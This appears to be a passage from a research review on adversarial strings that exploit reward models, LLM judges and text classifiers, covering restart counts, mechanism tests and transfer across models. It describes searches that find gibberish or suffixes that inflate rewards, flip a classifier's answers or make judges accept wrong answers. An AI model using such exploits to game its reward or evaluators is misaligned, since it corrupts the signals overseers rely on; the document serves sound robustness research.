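One result hints that related models share a weakness. Bukharin and colleagues repeated the judging with two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 405B. The Llama judge confirmed 99% of the attacks on the Skywork model and 82% of those on Nemotron 340B, but only 24% of those on Nemotron 70B, where people had confirmed 83%. Nemotron 70B is built on a Llama model, so the judge may share its weakness. Alternatively, any language model may easily overlook gibberish in the middle of a long text, though DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% of the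 attacks on Nemotron 70B, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### What the objective selects

The formula R₁ − λR₂ does more than remove good answers. With λ = 10, it would score three hypothetical responses, all assumed to be above the threshold, as follows.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | +2 | +2 | −18 |
| Gibberish that both models overrate | +5 | +5 | −45 |
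| Gibberish that only the target overrates | +1 | −3 | +31 |

Gibberish that both models overrate scores lowest on the training objective, even though the target gives it the highest reward. Training therefore drives the language model away from shared exploits even more strongly than from good answers. By design, the two models disagree on almost all the text that remains.

The 100% success rate therefore shows that accidental exploits exist for the prompts tested, but it is almost no evidence of how common they are. In the earlier illustration, a model had 10^52 high-scoring strings of 20 tokens. Even if a second model shared 99.9999% of them, 10^46 would still work on the first model alone. An attack that rewards disagreement between the models could find one of these for every prompt, as it could if the models shared none.

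Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it. They were collecting bad responses to retrain the target, so it does not matter much how typical those responses are.

The attack also only requires a response to get a higher reward from the target than the original language model's average. After that, the easiest way to improve further is usually to lower R₂. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scored far above GPT-5's answers. Accidents of training might lift a bad response slightly above average but not produce such extreme scores, so evidence about mildly overrated responses may not apply to the most extreme ones.

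Training a language model on the target's reward alone comes closer to a neutral search, since no second model influences what it finds. In the seed experiment it rarely succeeded, and its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. But this baseline started from a fluent language model and ran for only 150 steps. It shows what moderately excessive training tends to produce, but not what a search over all tokens would find.

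### What an unselected search would have to show

To estimate how many exploits are idiosyncratic, a researcher would have to search on one model, with no second model in the objective, and keep every string that reaches a preset score. People would then confirm that the strings are bad responses. Dropping strings because they look too sensible or too dull would also bias the estimate.

The next step would be to score the same strings on other models. Copies that differ only in their random seed matter most for the idiosyncratic view, because it predicts that most strings will fail even on them. If the strings worked on the copies but not on models with a different base model or different preference data, the researcher could trace the weakness to whichever of these had changed. When Crawford and colleagues made this kind of comparison for images, they got very different answers depending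 on how much the search was allowed to change.

Raw rewards from two models are not comparable, so the researcher would also need a common definition of success. One option is to count a string as successful on a model if it scores higher than 99% of ordinary responses to the same prompt. A string that scores extremely high on one model but only slightly above average on another would count as a failure on the second, so it would help to report the full spread of scores as well.

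The number of strings matters too, because a handful of failures cannot rule out a low but meaningful transfer rate. If 20 strings all failed on a second model, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. The searches would also have to be independent enough that the strings are not minor variations on one another.

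The answer would still depend on the search method. A gradient search that starts from a row of x's may find quite different exploits from a language model whose output passes through a code, and one could find mostly accidents while the other finds mostly shared weaknesses. For a developer who wants to train a chatbot on the reward model, the most relevant estimate would come from a search that resembles that training.

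## Whether independent restarts find the same thing

Repeated searches on one model often end at different strings. Comparing these restarts is the easiest first test of the shared and idiosyncratic views, because it needs only one model.

### What repeated searches have found

Wallace and colleagues tried several random restarts of their universal-trigger search. The restarts ended at similar losses, so they concluded that several effective triggers exist. They do not report how many restarts they ran or which strings they found.

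*Iterated Local Search*, which describes a family of optimisation methods, notes that on large problems, local searches from random starting points end at losses tightly clustered around an average. Unrelated end points can therefore have almost the same loss. Much better solutions usually exist, but random restarts hardly ever reach them. Finding a three-word trigger is a small problem, so the clustering should be weaker there. Even then, two triggers with the same loss may work in the same way or in completely different ways.

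Shin and colleagues ran their search ten times, each on a random subset of the training data, and plotted the best, worst and average accuracy. They describe the search as sometimes brittle. They did not compare the strings from different runs, and the runs were not pure restarts because the data changed each time.

The most detailed record comes from Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), who attacked Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe, in *FlipJev*. Jev reads a text and a developer's question about it, then returns a probability for each allowed answer. They gave it emails that mentioned a machine-learning course, asked whether each email did, and searched for a short suffix that would change the answer from yes to no. The suffix could not contain words that name the subject, such as "course", so the correct answer was always yes. The search used only Jev's probabilities. It kept the 16 best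 suffixes, made 64 altered versions of them in each round, and stopped at the first confirmed success or after 2,000 tries.

The 28 searches covered nine emails and started from six different texts. Eleven succeeded, each with a different suffix. But three of those suffixes differ from each other only in their colons, and nine of the eleven are phrased as questions about the label, such as whether "no" is accurate.

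Some of this convergence comes from the design of the experiment. After the first 16 searches, Liu and colleagues wrote four new starting texts in the forms those searches had converged on, and six of the eleven successes began from these. Only the other five can count as independent evidence. Three of them started from a claim that the correct answer is "no" and turned it into a question. The remaining two came from different starting texts on the same 12-token email. One repeats "classifier" eleven times and the other is a short jumble of words and symbols, but both contain the phrase "not mentioned".

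The search also drew its words from a list of 192 entries, so two runs were much more likely to pick the same word than with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The starting text affected whether a search succeeded. On the same eight emails, four searches succeeded when they started from the claim, and only one did when started from a direct command to output "no".

No comparable record of many restarts seems to exist for reward models. Christian and colleagues reported results from only a few starting strings, and Zhang and colleagues found two different patterns on the same reward model using two different codes.

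### What a count of different strings can prove

If 100 restarts produce 100 different strings, that puts a lower limit on the number of end points (strings at which the search can stop). The reasoning is the same as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes before two of them probably share a birthday.

Let there be N end points, all equally likely, and let K be the number of restarts. The second restart avoids the first one's end point with probability 1 − 1/N, the third avoids both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The probability that all K are different is therefore

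(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (K − 1)/N) ≈ exp(−K(K − 1)/(2N)).

With K = 100, this is exp(−4,950/N). It equals 5% when N = 4,950/ln 20, or about 1,650. If there were 1,650 end points or fewer, 100 restarts would include a repeat at least 95% of the time. A set of 100 different strings is therefore good evidence of more than about 1,650 end points. (Multiplying out the exact product instead of using the exponential raises the limit slightly, to about 1,690.)

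The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of restarts. Finding ten different strings in ten restarts gives a limit of about 18 end points, while finding 1,000 in 1,000 gives about 167,000. Restarts could never establish a number as large as the 10^52 exploits in the earlier illustration, because that would take more than 10^26 restarts.

Repeats can be rare when a problem has many equally good solutions. One version of the test problem in *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima* (2023) has about a billion, and a run of the algorithm finds about 11,000 of them. If each were drawn at random from the billion, the chance that at least two of them would be identical is about 6%.

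#### When some end points are more likely than others

Real end points are unlikely to be equally probable, because a search ends more often at a string it can reach from many starting points. Tiwari and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this on the smaller Skywork process reward model. With 100 tokens, their measure of the size of the high-reward region was 2.2 times as large around tokens found by search as around random ones. This suggests that searches tend to end in broad regions, but it does not show how the regions around different end points compare.

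If a restart reaches end point i with probability pᵢ, two restarts reach the same end point with probability Σpᵢ². This sum is 1/N when all N end points are equally likely and larger otherwise, so unequal probabilities make repeats more common. The lower limit of 1,650 end points still holds in the unequal case, because 100 restarts without a repeat would then imply more end points than the equal-probability calculation suggests.

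Repeats are much harder to interpret. Suppose one string attracts half of all restarts, and a million others share the other half equally. Then 100 restarts would return that string about 50 times, and the results could be mistaken for evidence of one main weakness and a few dozen minor ones. Even if all 100 restarts ended at the same string, this would show only that the other end points, however many there are, together attract less than about 3% of restarts.

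Ecologists usually estimate the size of an animal population by capture and recapture, and the same method can estimate how many different trigger strings restarts could end on. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the method. Ecologists catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, later catch n₂, and count the n₁₂ that already have tags. They estimate the population as n₁n₂/n₁₂. If two batches of restarts each gave 100 different strings, with five in common, the estimate would be about 2,000 end points. The formula assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch. If some strings are easier to find than others, they turn up in both batches more often, which makes the estimate too low.

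#### What counts as different

The number of distinct results also depends on the rule for treating two results as the same. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) estimates the number of optima in small planning problems by running gradient ascent from 50 random starts and grouping runs that end at nearly the same value. Its counts are lower limits, partly because 50 starts can miss some optima and partly because the grouping merges different optima with similar values. Grouping Wallace and colleagues' restarts by loss might put them all in one group. Counting exact strings overcounts instead, because it treats two of Liu and colleagues' suffixes that differ only by a colon as separate discoveries.

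### How one mechanism can produce many strings

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how many nonsense prompts can make a language model produce the same text. They used a variant of greedy coordinate gradient to find ten-token prompts that made a model produce a particular ordinary sentence or phrase, and collected 208 such prompts for their main model, Pythia-6.9B.

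The first step was to delete as many tokens as possible without changing the model's output. At least one token could be deleted from 73% of the prompts, and these prompts lost an average of 2.6 tokens each. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of those that remained. The search has to fill all ten positions, so some of the strangest tokens in a prompt may be there only because the length was fixed.

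They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. An average of 303 replacements per token left the output unchanged, but the median was only 15 because the tokens fell into two rough groups. Filler tokens could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens, while key tokens could be replaced by only a few, often with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could almost never be replaced.

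These averages imply that a prompt with about eight remaining tokens has roughly 2,400 variants that differ from it in one token and have exactly the same effect. That is more than the 1,650 end points that 100 restarts would establish if they all ended in different strings. Rakotonirina and colleagues changed only one token at a time, and changing several fillers at once might give far more variants. Their prompts also had to produce an exact output, whereas a trigger only has to move a score far enough, so a trigger may well have more working variants. Some variants would score better than others, so a search would not stop at all of them, but 100 different strings could still all be versions of one exploit.

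Wallace and colleagues tested how changing the order of a trigger's tokens affected a model that answers questions about a passage. Each trigger contained a false answer, surrounded by words that led the model to choose it. They shuffled the surrounding words ten times and measured how often the model gave the false answer.

| Question type | Success in the original order | Share of that success kept by an average shuffle | Share kept by the best of ten shuffles |
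|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 5% | 21% |
| Who | 34.4% | 81% | 89% |
| When | 39.4% | 54% | 96% |
| Where | 42.9% | 81% | 95% |

Wallace and colleagues summarise the success of shuffled triggers as low on average and close to the original at best, but the results vary more than this across question types. For "why" questions, even the best shuffle lost most of the effect, while for "who" and "where" questions, an average shuffle kept about four-fifths of it. One reason may be that the trigger for "where" questions contains "where" four times, so some shuffles hardly change it. When word order matters this little, restarts can return the same trigger in many different orders.

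### Testing whether two strings work in the same way

#### Shared tokens

The simplest way to compare two strings is to check whether they share tokens. Christian and colleagues started one search for the lowest reward from a row of about 20 x's and another from 12 positive words, and both ended at strings that contain "SBATCH" and "invokingState". Two strings of these lengths drawn at random from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would share even one token only about once in a thousand tries. In three shorter searches, each for the worst three-token answer to a different question, every result included "endphp". This reward model clearly scores certain tokens especially low, and separate searches find them.

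A lack of shared tokens is weaker evidence that two strings work by different mechanisms. One string may contain "Tehran" where another contains "Iran", so it helps to compare the tokens' meanings as well as checking for exact matches. Filler tokens also lower the overlap, so deleting them first would make the comparison fairer.

Shared tokens can also come from the text the search starts with. Liu and colleagues looked for universal suffixes on nine further datasets, each with its own question, such as whether a news item is about sport. Six of the nine suffixes contain the word "question", but all nine searches started from the same text, which also contained it. Restarts from unrelated texts would show whether the search tends to find "question" or only fails to remove it.

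#### Deleting and changing tokens

Another test is to check which tokens a string needs. The nine universal suffixes for Jev changed the answer on 46% of 264 documents not used in the search. Suffixes that contained the word "question" worked on only 4% of documents once it was removed. Replacing a negative label word with its opposite, such as "no" with "yes", reduced the rate to 3%, and shuffling the tokens reduced it to zero. Most of these suffixes therefore depend on the same few words in a particular order, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than the presence of those words alone.

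Such tests need ordinary text as a control. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* reports that both optimised and natural prompts rely heavily on nouns and punctuation. If two nonsense strings both fail without their punctuation, this may reflect how the model processes any text.

A token that helps a string succeed on one model may hurt it on another. When Wallace and colleagues removed single words from their question-answering triggers, success always fell on the model used in the search, but removing some words raised success on another model. One trigger can therefore combine words that exploit a shared weakness with words that suit only one model.

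#### Changing the conditions

Strings that work the same way should respond alike when something around them changes. Liu and colleagues made two such changes, and their results suggest that the nine suffixes work in at least two ways.

The first change added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. The second had Jev choose between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true. I grouped the suffixes below by whether they keep the full form of the starting text, a question about whether a negative label is accurate.

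| Documents on which the answer changed | Five suffixes that keep the full form | Other four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 80 of 150 | 42 of 114 |
| With the warning | 148 of 150 | 7 of 114 |
| With named options | 0 of 150 | about 34 of 114 |

The warning made the five suffixes work almost every time but nearly disabled the other four. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the wording of the warning, which contains "question", "label" and "output". When they deleted "question" from three of the five suffixes, those three stopped working under the original question but still worked on most documents with the warning, apparently because the warning contained the missing word.

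Liu and colleagues conclude that the suffixes act as fixed patterns of words, and that Jev does not obey them as instructions. The evidence for this is good for five of the nine suffixes. The other four fit less well because they behaved roughly as instructions should, affecting both forms of the question and losing their force after a warning. However, shuffling disabled all nine.

The form of the question also affects what a search finds. On two of the datasets, Liu and colleagues searched against the version with named options. The new suffixes changed the named-option answer on 22 of 60 documents but changed the true-or-false answer on only two. One classifier can therefore have separate weaknesses for two versions of the same question, and restarts that all use one version would miss the other weakness.

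#### Comparing internal shifts

Researchers with access to a scorer's weights can compare how strings affect its internal computation. A trigger shifts *h*, the vector from which the scorer computes its score, by some vector Δ. Two triggers that work in the same way should shift *h* in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for shifts in the same direction and 0 for shifts at right angles.

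This measure is biased upward at the last layer. A linear head computes the reward as *w·h*, so a trigger that shifts *h* by *Δ* raises the reward by *w·Δ*. Any two successful triggers must therefore both move *h* in the direction of *w*. Suppose each shift has equal-length parts along *w* and at right angles to it, and the right-angle parts of the two shifts are unrelated. The cosine similarity between the shifts is still 0.5, even though the triggers have nothing in common except that they raise the reward.

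Researchers could reduce this problem by removing the part along *w* before comparing the shifts, or by comparing them at earlier layers. Good answers with equally high rewards would be a useful control, because any similarity the strings share with them isn't specific to the exploit. Researchers could then subtract the shared part of the shift while the scorer runs. If this made several different strings lose their effect, that would be stronger evidence than similarity alone.

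*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied language models rather than scorers. It reported that the success of many separately found strings correlated with movement along one internal direction.

Other models offer one more comparison, since strings that exploit the same weakness should tend to succeed and fail on the same models.

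### Why one mechanism may still be an accident

An accident of training can produce many strings that work through one mechanism, so even if these tests showed that 100 different strings all did so, that would not be enough to establish the shared view. In the earlier two-feature reward model, restarts on run A could keep finding new strings with a large second feature. They would all work through the same randomly set weight, and they would all fail on run B.

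Exploits can work through a variety of mechanisms without being accidents. For example, the trigger words for natural language inference exploited several separate associations, such as the one between "nobody" and contradiction, but these all came from the data that the classifiers shared.

Restarts can show that a model has many exploits, and further tests on that model can show whether the exploits share a mechanism. Finding out whether a separately trained model has the same weakness requires scoring the strings on that model too.

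## Whether the strings transfer to other models

A transfer test takes strings that a search found on one model, the source model, and scores them on another, the test model. How much we can conclude from a success or failure depends on what the two models have in common.

Some results that researchers call transfer involve only one model. Liu and colleagues searched for a suffix using scientific papers and a question about computer science. The suffix then changed Jev's answer on 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets with different questions, such as whether a news item is about sport. The suffix therefore generalised to new inputs and tasks, but Jev's weights were the same throughout, so a quirk of those weights could explain the result.

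### How similar the two models are

| How the test model differs | What a success suggests | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The exploit is not an accident of one training run | The exploit is such an accident |
| Size | The cause lies in the training data or the model family | The exploit depends on details of one size, or on the run |
| Architecture | The cause lies in the training data | The cause may be the source's design, or how it splits text into tokens |
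| Base model | The cause lies in the preference data, or in something that base models have in common | The cause may be the source's base model, or an accident |
| Training data | The cause lies in the base model, or in a pattern that occurs in many datasets | The cause may be the source's own data, or an accident |

The rows are ordered roughly from the most similar models to the least similar, but the base model and the training data can change independently. A reward model built on Llama can share its preference data with one built on Gemma, or share its base model with one trained on different preference data. If both change and a string fails to transfer, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible.

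A string's failure to transfer is most informative when the two models are nearly identical. If it fails on a copy that differs only in its random seed, neither the data nor the base model can account for much of its effect. Failure on a distant model is weak evidence, because the string may still work on every reward model built on Llama. Success is more informative when the models differ, because a string that works on a model with a different base model and different data must exploit something widespread. A string that works on a seed copy could exploit anything the two copies share.

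### A simple model of shared and specific error

A small calculation shows how a string can score extremely high on one model and only slightly high on another. Suppose the scores of a string on models A and B are

s_A = q + c + d_A and s_B = q + c + d_B,

where *q* is the string's real quality, *c* is an error that both models make, and d_A and d_B are errors specific to each model. Suppose also that the search considers only nonsense, all of it equally bad. If scores are measured from the average for such strings, *q* is zero and drops out. Let the errors be independent and follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for the shared error and 3 for each specific error.

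A search on A finds a string that scores +8, so c + d_A = 8. Many splits would give this total, and the most likely one minimises

c²/1 + (8 − c)²/3,

since each term measures how improbable an error of that size is. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2c = 2(8 − c)/3, so c = 2 and d_A = 6. With bell curves, the most likely split is also the average one. The search never looked at model B, so d_B still averages zero, and the expected score on B is +2. In general, the expected share that carries over is the shared variance divided by the total variance, here 1/(1 + 3).

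Individual strings' scores on B vary around that average. Given the score on A, the shared error still has a variance of 0.75, and B's own error adds 3, so the standard deviation of the score on B is about 1.94. The apparent transfer rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| Score that counts as success on B | Strings found at +8 on A | Random nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85% | 50% |
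| Above +4 | 15% | 2.3% |
| Above +8 | 0.1% | 0.003% |

Two researchers who test the same strings on the same models could report very different results, from most strings transferring to almost none, depending on what they count as transfer. Both would find that strings from the search score higher than random strings on the other models, which is the sign that the models share an error.

The shared part also depends on which two models are compared. Suppose strings that scored +8 on the model they were found on averaged +6 on copies trained with different seeds and +2 on models with a different base model. In this simple model, a quarter of the error variance would be specific to one training run, half would come from the base model, and a quarter would be common to all the models.

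#### Where the bell curve fails

The bell-curve assumption is weakest for extreme scores, which are the ones a search looks for. Zhang and colleagues scored eight random responses per prompt on their Llama-based reward model, and the best and worst differed by 1.83 points on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.64. The strings from the stronger attack scored about 47 points above the random average, or more than 70 standard deviations. Random samples can't show whether scores still follow the curve that far out.

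Transfer could be much lower or much higher than the calculation suggests. Suppose one string in a billion has an additional model-specific error of +16, perhaps because it activates a feature that training never constrained. Under the bell curves alone, a score of +16 is eight standard deviations above average and has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Nearly every string that scores +16 would therefore be one of the rare ones, and the expected score of such a string on the other model would be close to 0 instead of +4. If the rare jumps were in the shared error instead, the expected score would be close to +16. A sample of a million random strings would almost certainly include none of the rare ones, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases.

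Kwa and colleagues split rewards into real value and error. Some of their theorems require the two to be independent, which does not seem to hold in practice. Their searches covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so they could not rule out that the reward distribution has a heavier tail than the one they saw.

### Evidence from text classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison of test models in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 classifiers on film reviews and on news items, then attacked each with synonym swaps tailored to individual texts. These swaps are not nonsense triggers, but the study varied one property of the classifiers at a time and used a copy with another random seed as the baseline.

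On the news items, one attack's transfer rate was 29 percentage points lower when the test model split text differently, for example into characters instead of words, than when the test model was a copy of the original trained from a different random seed. Changing the architecture lowered the rate by 20 points, changing the word embeddings by 9 and changing the depth by 7. The changes ranked in the same order on both datasets and with a second attack, but none lowered the second attack's rate by more than 5 points. The search method can therefore matter more than how similar the models are.

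Attacks also transferred more often in one direction than the other. Those found on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, fooled BERT and related transformers 19.0% of the time. Those found on the transformers fooled the LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the transformers spread their attention over more words, so changing a few keywords affected them less. Researchers who ran only the first test would have underestimated what the two kinds of model share.

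Attacks that edit a text until the classifier errs may also understate the weaknesses that models share. They usually stop as soon as the label changes, when the text is only just past the boundary. If the test model's boundary is slightly different, the attack can fail there even if both models react to the edits in the same way. A search that keeps raising the score after the label changes avoids this problem.

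Some word swaps worked on every classifier. In a news item about NASA's budget, replacing "cut" with "contract" made all 63 give the wrong category. Yuan and colleagues found such swaps by attacking several dissimilar classifiers at once and extracting general replacement rules from the results. Because they selected the rules for wide transfer, these examples show that shared exploits exist but not how common they are.

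#### Triggers made of readable phrases

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested universal triggers rather than edits to single texts. The search used gradients to adjust a list of random numbers, which a text generator turned into a phrase, instead of choosing tokens directly. It kept the numbers close enough to their starting values for the phrase to stay fairly natural. One resulting phrase, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%.

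They then tried such triggers on a classifier with a different architecture or different training data.

| Source model | Test model | Drop in accuracy, positive reviews | Drop in accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.9 points | 51.2 points |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.3 points | 25.3 points |
| LSTM trained on single sentences from reviews | LSTM trained on IMDB reviews | 28.9 points | 18.1 points |
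| LSTM trained on IMDB reviews | LSTM trained on single sentences from reviews | 33.7 points | 30.1 points |

All eight drops, including those between datasets, are large enough to matter. A coincidence in one dataset, such as an actor's name that appears only in unfavourable reviews, would not usually carry over to another, so these triggers must depend on something that film reviews have in common.

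However, the triggers may transfer partly because of what their words ordinarily mean. An accident sounds bad, and the best trigger for making negative reviews look positive contains "deeply affected", which a critic might write as praise. Song and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words, as Wallace and colleagues had done, but a phrase can sound positive or negative without containing any of them. Song and colleagues report transfer only for the readable triggers. Testing nonsense triggers from the same source models would have shown whether readability helps transfer.

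A trigger that works on most inputs is not necessarily more likely to work on other models. For image classifiers, the reverse seems to hold. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that universal perturbations transferred less well than ordinary ones, both to a network trained from a different random seed and to a different architecture.

### Searching on two copies of a model

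Wallace and colleagues compared triggers found on one model with triggers found on two copies that differed only in their random seed. The models extract the answer to a question from a passage of text, so they are not classifiers in the usual sense, but the experiment is directly relevant to which errors models share and which are specific to one model. Each trigger contained a false answer surrounded by other words, and counted as successful only if the model returned exactly that answer.

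The source model was BiDAF, a fairly simple model for its time. The three test models were QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently, one with ELMo and one with a character-level network. The table averages the results for "who", "when" and "where" questions.

| Trigger | Success on BiDAF | Average success on the three test models |
|---|---|---|
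| The false answer alone | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| The false answer among words chosen from word counts | 24.8% | 18.0% |
| Found on one BiDAF model | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Found on two BiDAF models | 38.9% | 21.3% |

The false answer alone sometimes succeeds, because a model may pick any prominent name when the answer should be a name, so it is the right baseline for judging the surrounding words. Words found on one BiDAF model added 26.6 points on that model but only 5.7 on the test models, so about a fifth of the gain carried over. Words found on two copies of BiDAF added 19.1 points on BiDAF and 11.8 on the test models, so about three-fifths of the gain carried over.

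The simple model behaves roughly this way. Averaging over two models leaves the variance of the shared error at 1 and halves the variance of the specific error from 3 to 1.5, so the share expected to carry over rises from 25% to 40%. The search is also somewhat less successful on its original model, because it can no longer exploit that model's own errors as freely.

The word-count triggers did slightly better on the test models than the triggers found on one BiDAF model. They were made without gradient search, from words that often appear next to answers of the right type in the training data. The comparison somewhat favors them, because Wallace and colleagues made 20 random selections for each type of question and reported the one with the best average across all the models. Still, it suggests that much of the single-model search's gain on BiDAF was specific to BiDAF, and that the part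 that transferred came largely from the training data.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The "where" trigger found on one model succeeded on 5.9% of questions with the ELMo version, while the one found on two copies succeeded on 30.7%. For "when" questions, the trigger found on two copies succeeded on 24.8% with the ELMo version, slightly below the 26.5% for the false answer alone. Without that baseline, 24.8% would look like successful transfer.

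The table omits "why" questions because both searches returned the same trigger for them. That trigger succeeded on 31.6% of questions with BiDAF and on 49.7% with the ELMo version, which the search had not used. A trigger can therefore succeed more often on a test model than on the model used to find it, if the test model is more prone to the error they share.

#### Deleting words that don't transfer

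Wallace and colleagues also removed tokens from the triggers found on two copies to find the shortened versions that worked best on the ELMo model. Removing two punctuation marks and the word "known" from the "why" trigger raised its success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. The "where" trigger improved from 30.7% to 51.3% and the "when" trigger from 24.8% to 42.8%, but the "who" trigger improved only from 7.3% to 9.5%.

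Every such deletion lowered success on BiDAF, so the search had partly fitted BiDAF's own errors. But the higher figures don't measure transfer alone, because the researchers chose the deletions by querying the ELMo model, which was in effect a short second search on the test model. They could have measured transfer by choosing the deletions on one unseen model and testing them on another.

They also experimented on a text generator rather than a scorer, and the model's size made little difference. A trigger they found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text in 63% of that model's outputs and 58% of the 345-million-parameter version's outputs.

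### Evidence from reward models and judges

Few transfer results exist for reward models, and hardly any concern nonsense. No published study seems to have found gibberish by searching against a single reward model and then scored it on several others with proper controls. Zhang and colleagues separately attacked a Llama-based and a Qwen-based reward model from the same series, which would be a good pair for such a test, but they do not report how either model scored the strings found on the other.

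Much more work exists on chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still describes transfer between models and model families as weak for current versions of greedy coordinate gradient. These searches look for strings that make a model produce particular text, an effect that may be harder to transfer than a shift in a single score.

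#### The Adv-RM transfer test

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether their attacks on each of three large reward models also worked on the other two. They report some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

The strings failed to transfer partly because the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B both penalised high scores from Nemotron 70B, the second model in each attack. Their failure on Nemotron 70B is therefore almost no evidence of how often an ordinary exploit would transfer.

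The attack on Nemotron 70B used an unreleased NVIDIA model as its second model, so the objective did not directly penalise a high score from Nemotron 340B. Failure to transfer from Nemotron 70B to Nemotron 340B is therefore better evidence that the exploit is specific to Nemotron 70B. But Nemotron 70B is built on Llama 3.1 and Nemotron 340B on NVIDIA's own base model, so the gibberish that fooled Nemotron 70B might still fool other reward models built on Llama.

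A heavy penalty on the second model's score should also remove errors that the second model shares with the other models. The weak transfer that remained therefore suggests that the models share some errors that Nemotron 70B or NVIDIA's unreleased model does not make.

#### Judges from the same family

More recent tests use language models as judges. Li and colleagues collected strings that made general-purpose judges accept wrong answers, then tried them on other judges. They separated strings found on the test judge's own model family from those found on other families. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string in the pool succeeded.

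| Test judge | Strings from the same family | Strings from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, built on Llama | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR, built on Qwen | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99.4% | 98.3% |

The Omni-Judge result is strong evidence that Llama models share a weakness, because none of these strings came from searches on Omni-Judge. The number of strings does not explain the gap, since the pool from other families was larger (572 strings against 265). The strings from other families worked mainly through text that a filter could remove.

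Qwen3 30B accepts many wrong answers when the response is just "Okay,", so the almost perfect transfer it seems to show between families may not depend on any special property of the strings. The researchers also used this judge in the original search, so its same-family figure does not measure transfer alone. Qwen2.5-RLVR, which its developers trained specifically to check answers, resisted strings even from its own family, so a shared base model does not guarantee transfer.

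Li and colleagues also searched on Omni-Judge directly and found surprisingly few strings that fooled it. Of 526 strings that it accepted, 491 contained the correct answer, so accepting them was not a mistake. The other 35 each worked on only one question, while strings from other Llama models fooled Omni-Judge on nearly every question. The search draws its candidates from text that the judge itself is likely to generate, and Omni-Judge tends to generate attempts at an answer, so the search misses the strings that fool it most reliably.

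In another case, poor transfer hid a weakness. A judge called General-Verifier accepted wrong answers on less than 4% of questions in every dataset when tested with strings found on other models. But strings that imitated the markers in its own chat format got it to accept wrong answers on 32% of competition mathematics questions.

#### Results on scores rather than verdicts

Li and colleagues ran one small test on a model that returns a score. They took strings found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that rates responses from 1 to 5, using 100 responses that annotators had rejected. LMUnit gave 37.7% of these responses a score of at least 4 without a string and 80.9% with one, averaged over the strings. The strings transferred despite large differences in the models' size and form of output, but both models are built on Llama.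 The strings were also fairly ordinary text, of the kind a language model might write, rather than gibberish from a gradient search.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), which studies models that grade their own answers and then train on the grades, also suggests that attacks transfer better within a model family. It reports that attacks prepared on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model worked better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than attacks prepared on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did. The Qwen model was much closer in size to the larger Llama model, so family seems to have mattered more than size.

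Readable text can transfer between families too. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to write short instructions that make another language model's answers score higher with the judge Command R+. Three other judges also scored these answers higher than answers from any competing method. In the simple model's terms, the high scores could reflect shared error or real quality, since the instructions may have improved the answers. Nonsense is more useful for studying errors because its quality is plainly low, so a high score from a second model must be a mistake.

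### Controls for a transfer test

Random strings of the same length show whether a test model reacts to the particular string or to any unexpected text. When Liu and colleagues added a neutral note instead of a suffix, Jev's answer did not change on any document. LMUnit's rise from 37.7% to 80.9% would be more convincing with a similar comparison, because the 37.7% comes from responses without any added text. The random and original strings should have the same length in the test model's tokens, since 20 tokens on the source model may become 35 on a model with another vocabulary. Shuffling the original string's tokens is a stricter control, because it keeps any effect of unusual words.

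Differences between tokenisers can also break a string before the test model scores it. Rescoring the converted text on the source model catches only some of this damage. For example, a reserved token in Llama's vocabulary has no equivalent in Gemma's, so Gemma's tokeniser would split the token's name into ordinary word pieces. Two reward models built on the same Llama model have the same vocabulary, so if a string fails to transfer between them, conversion can't be the cause. It would help to report results separately for models that share a tokeniser.

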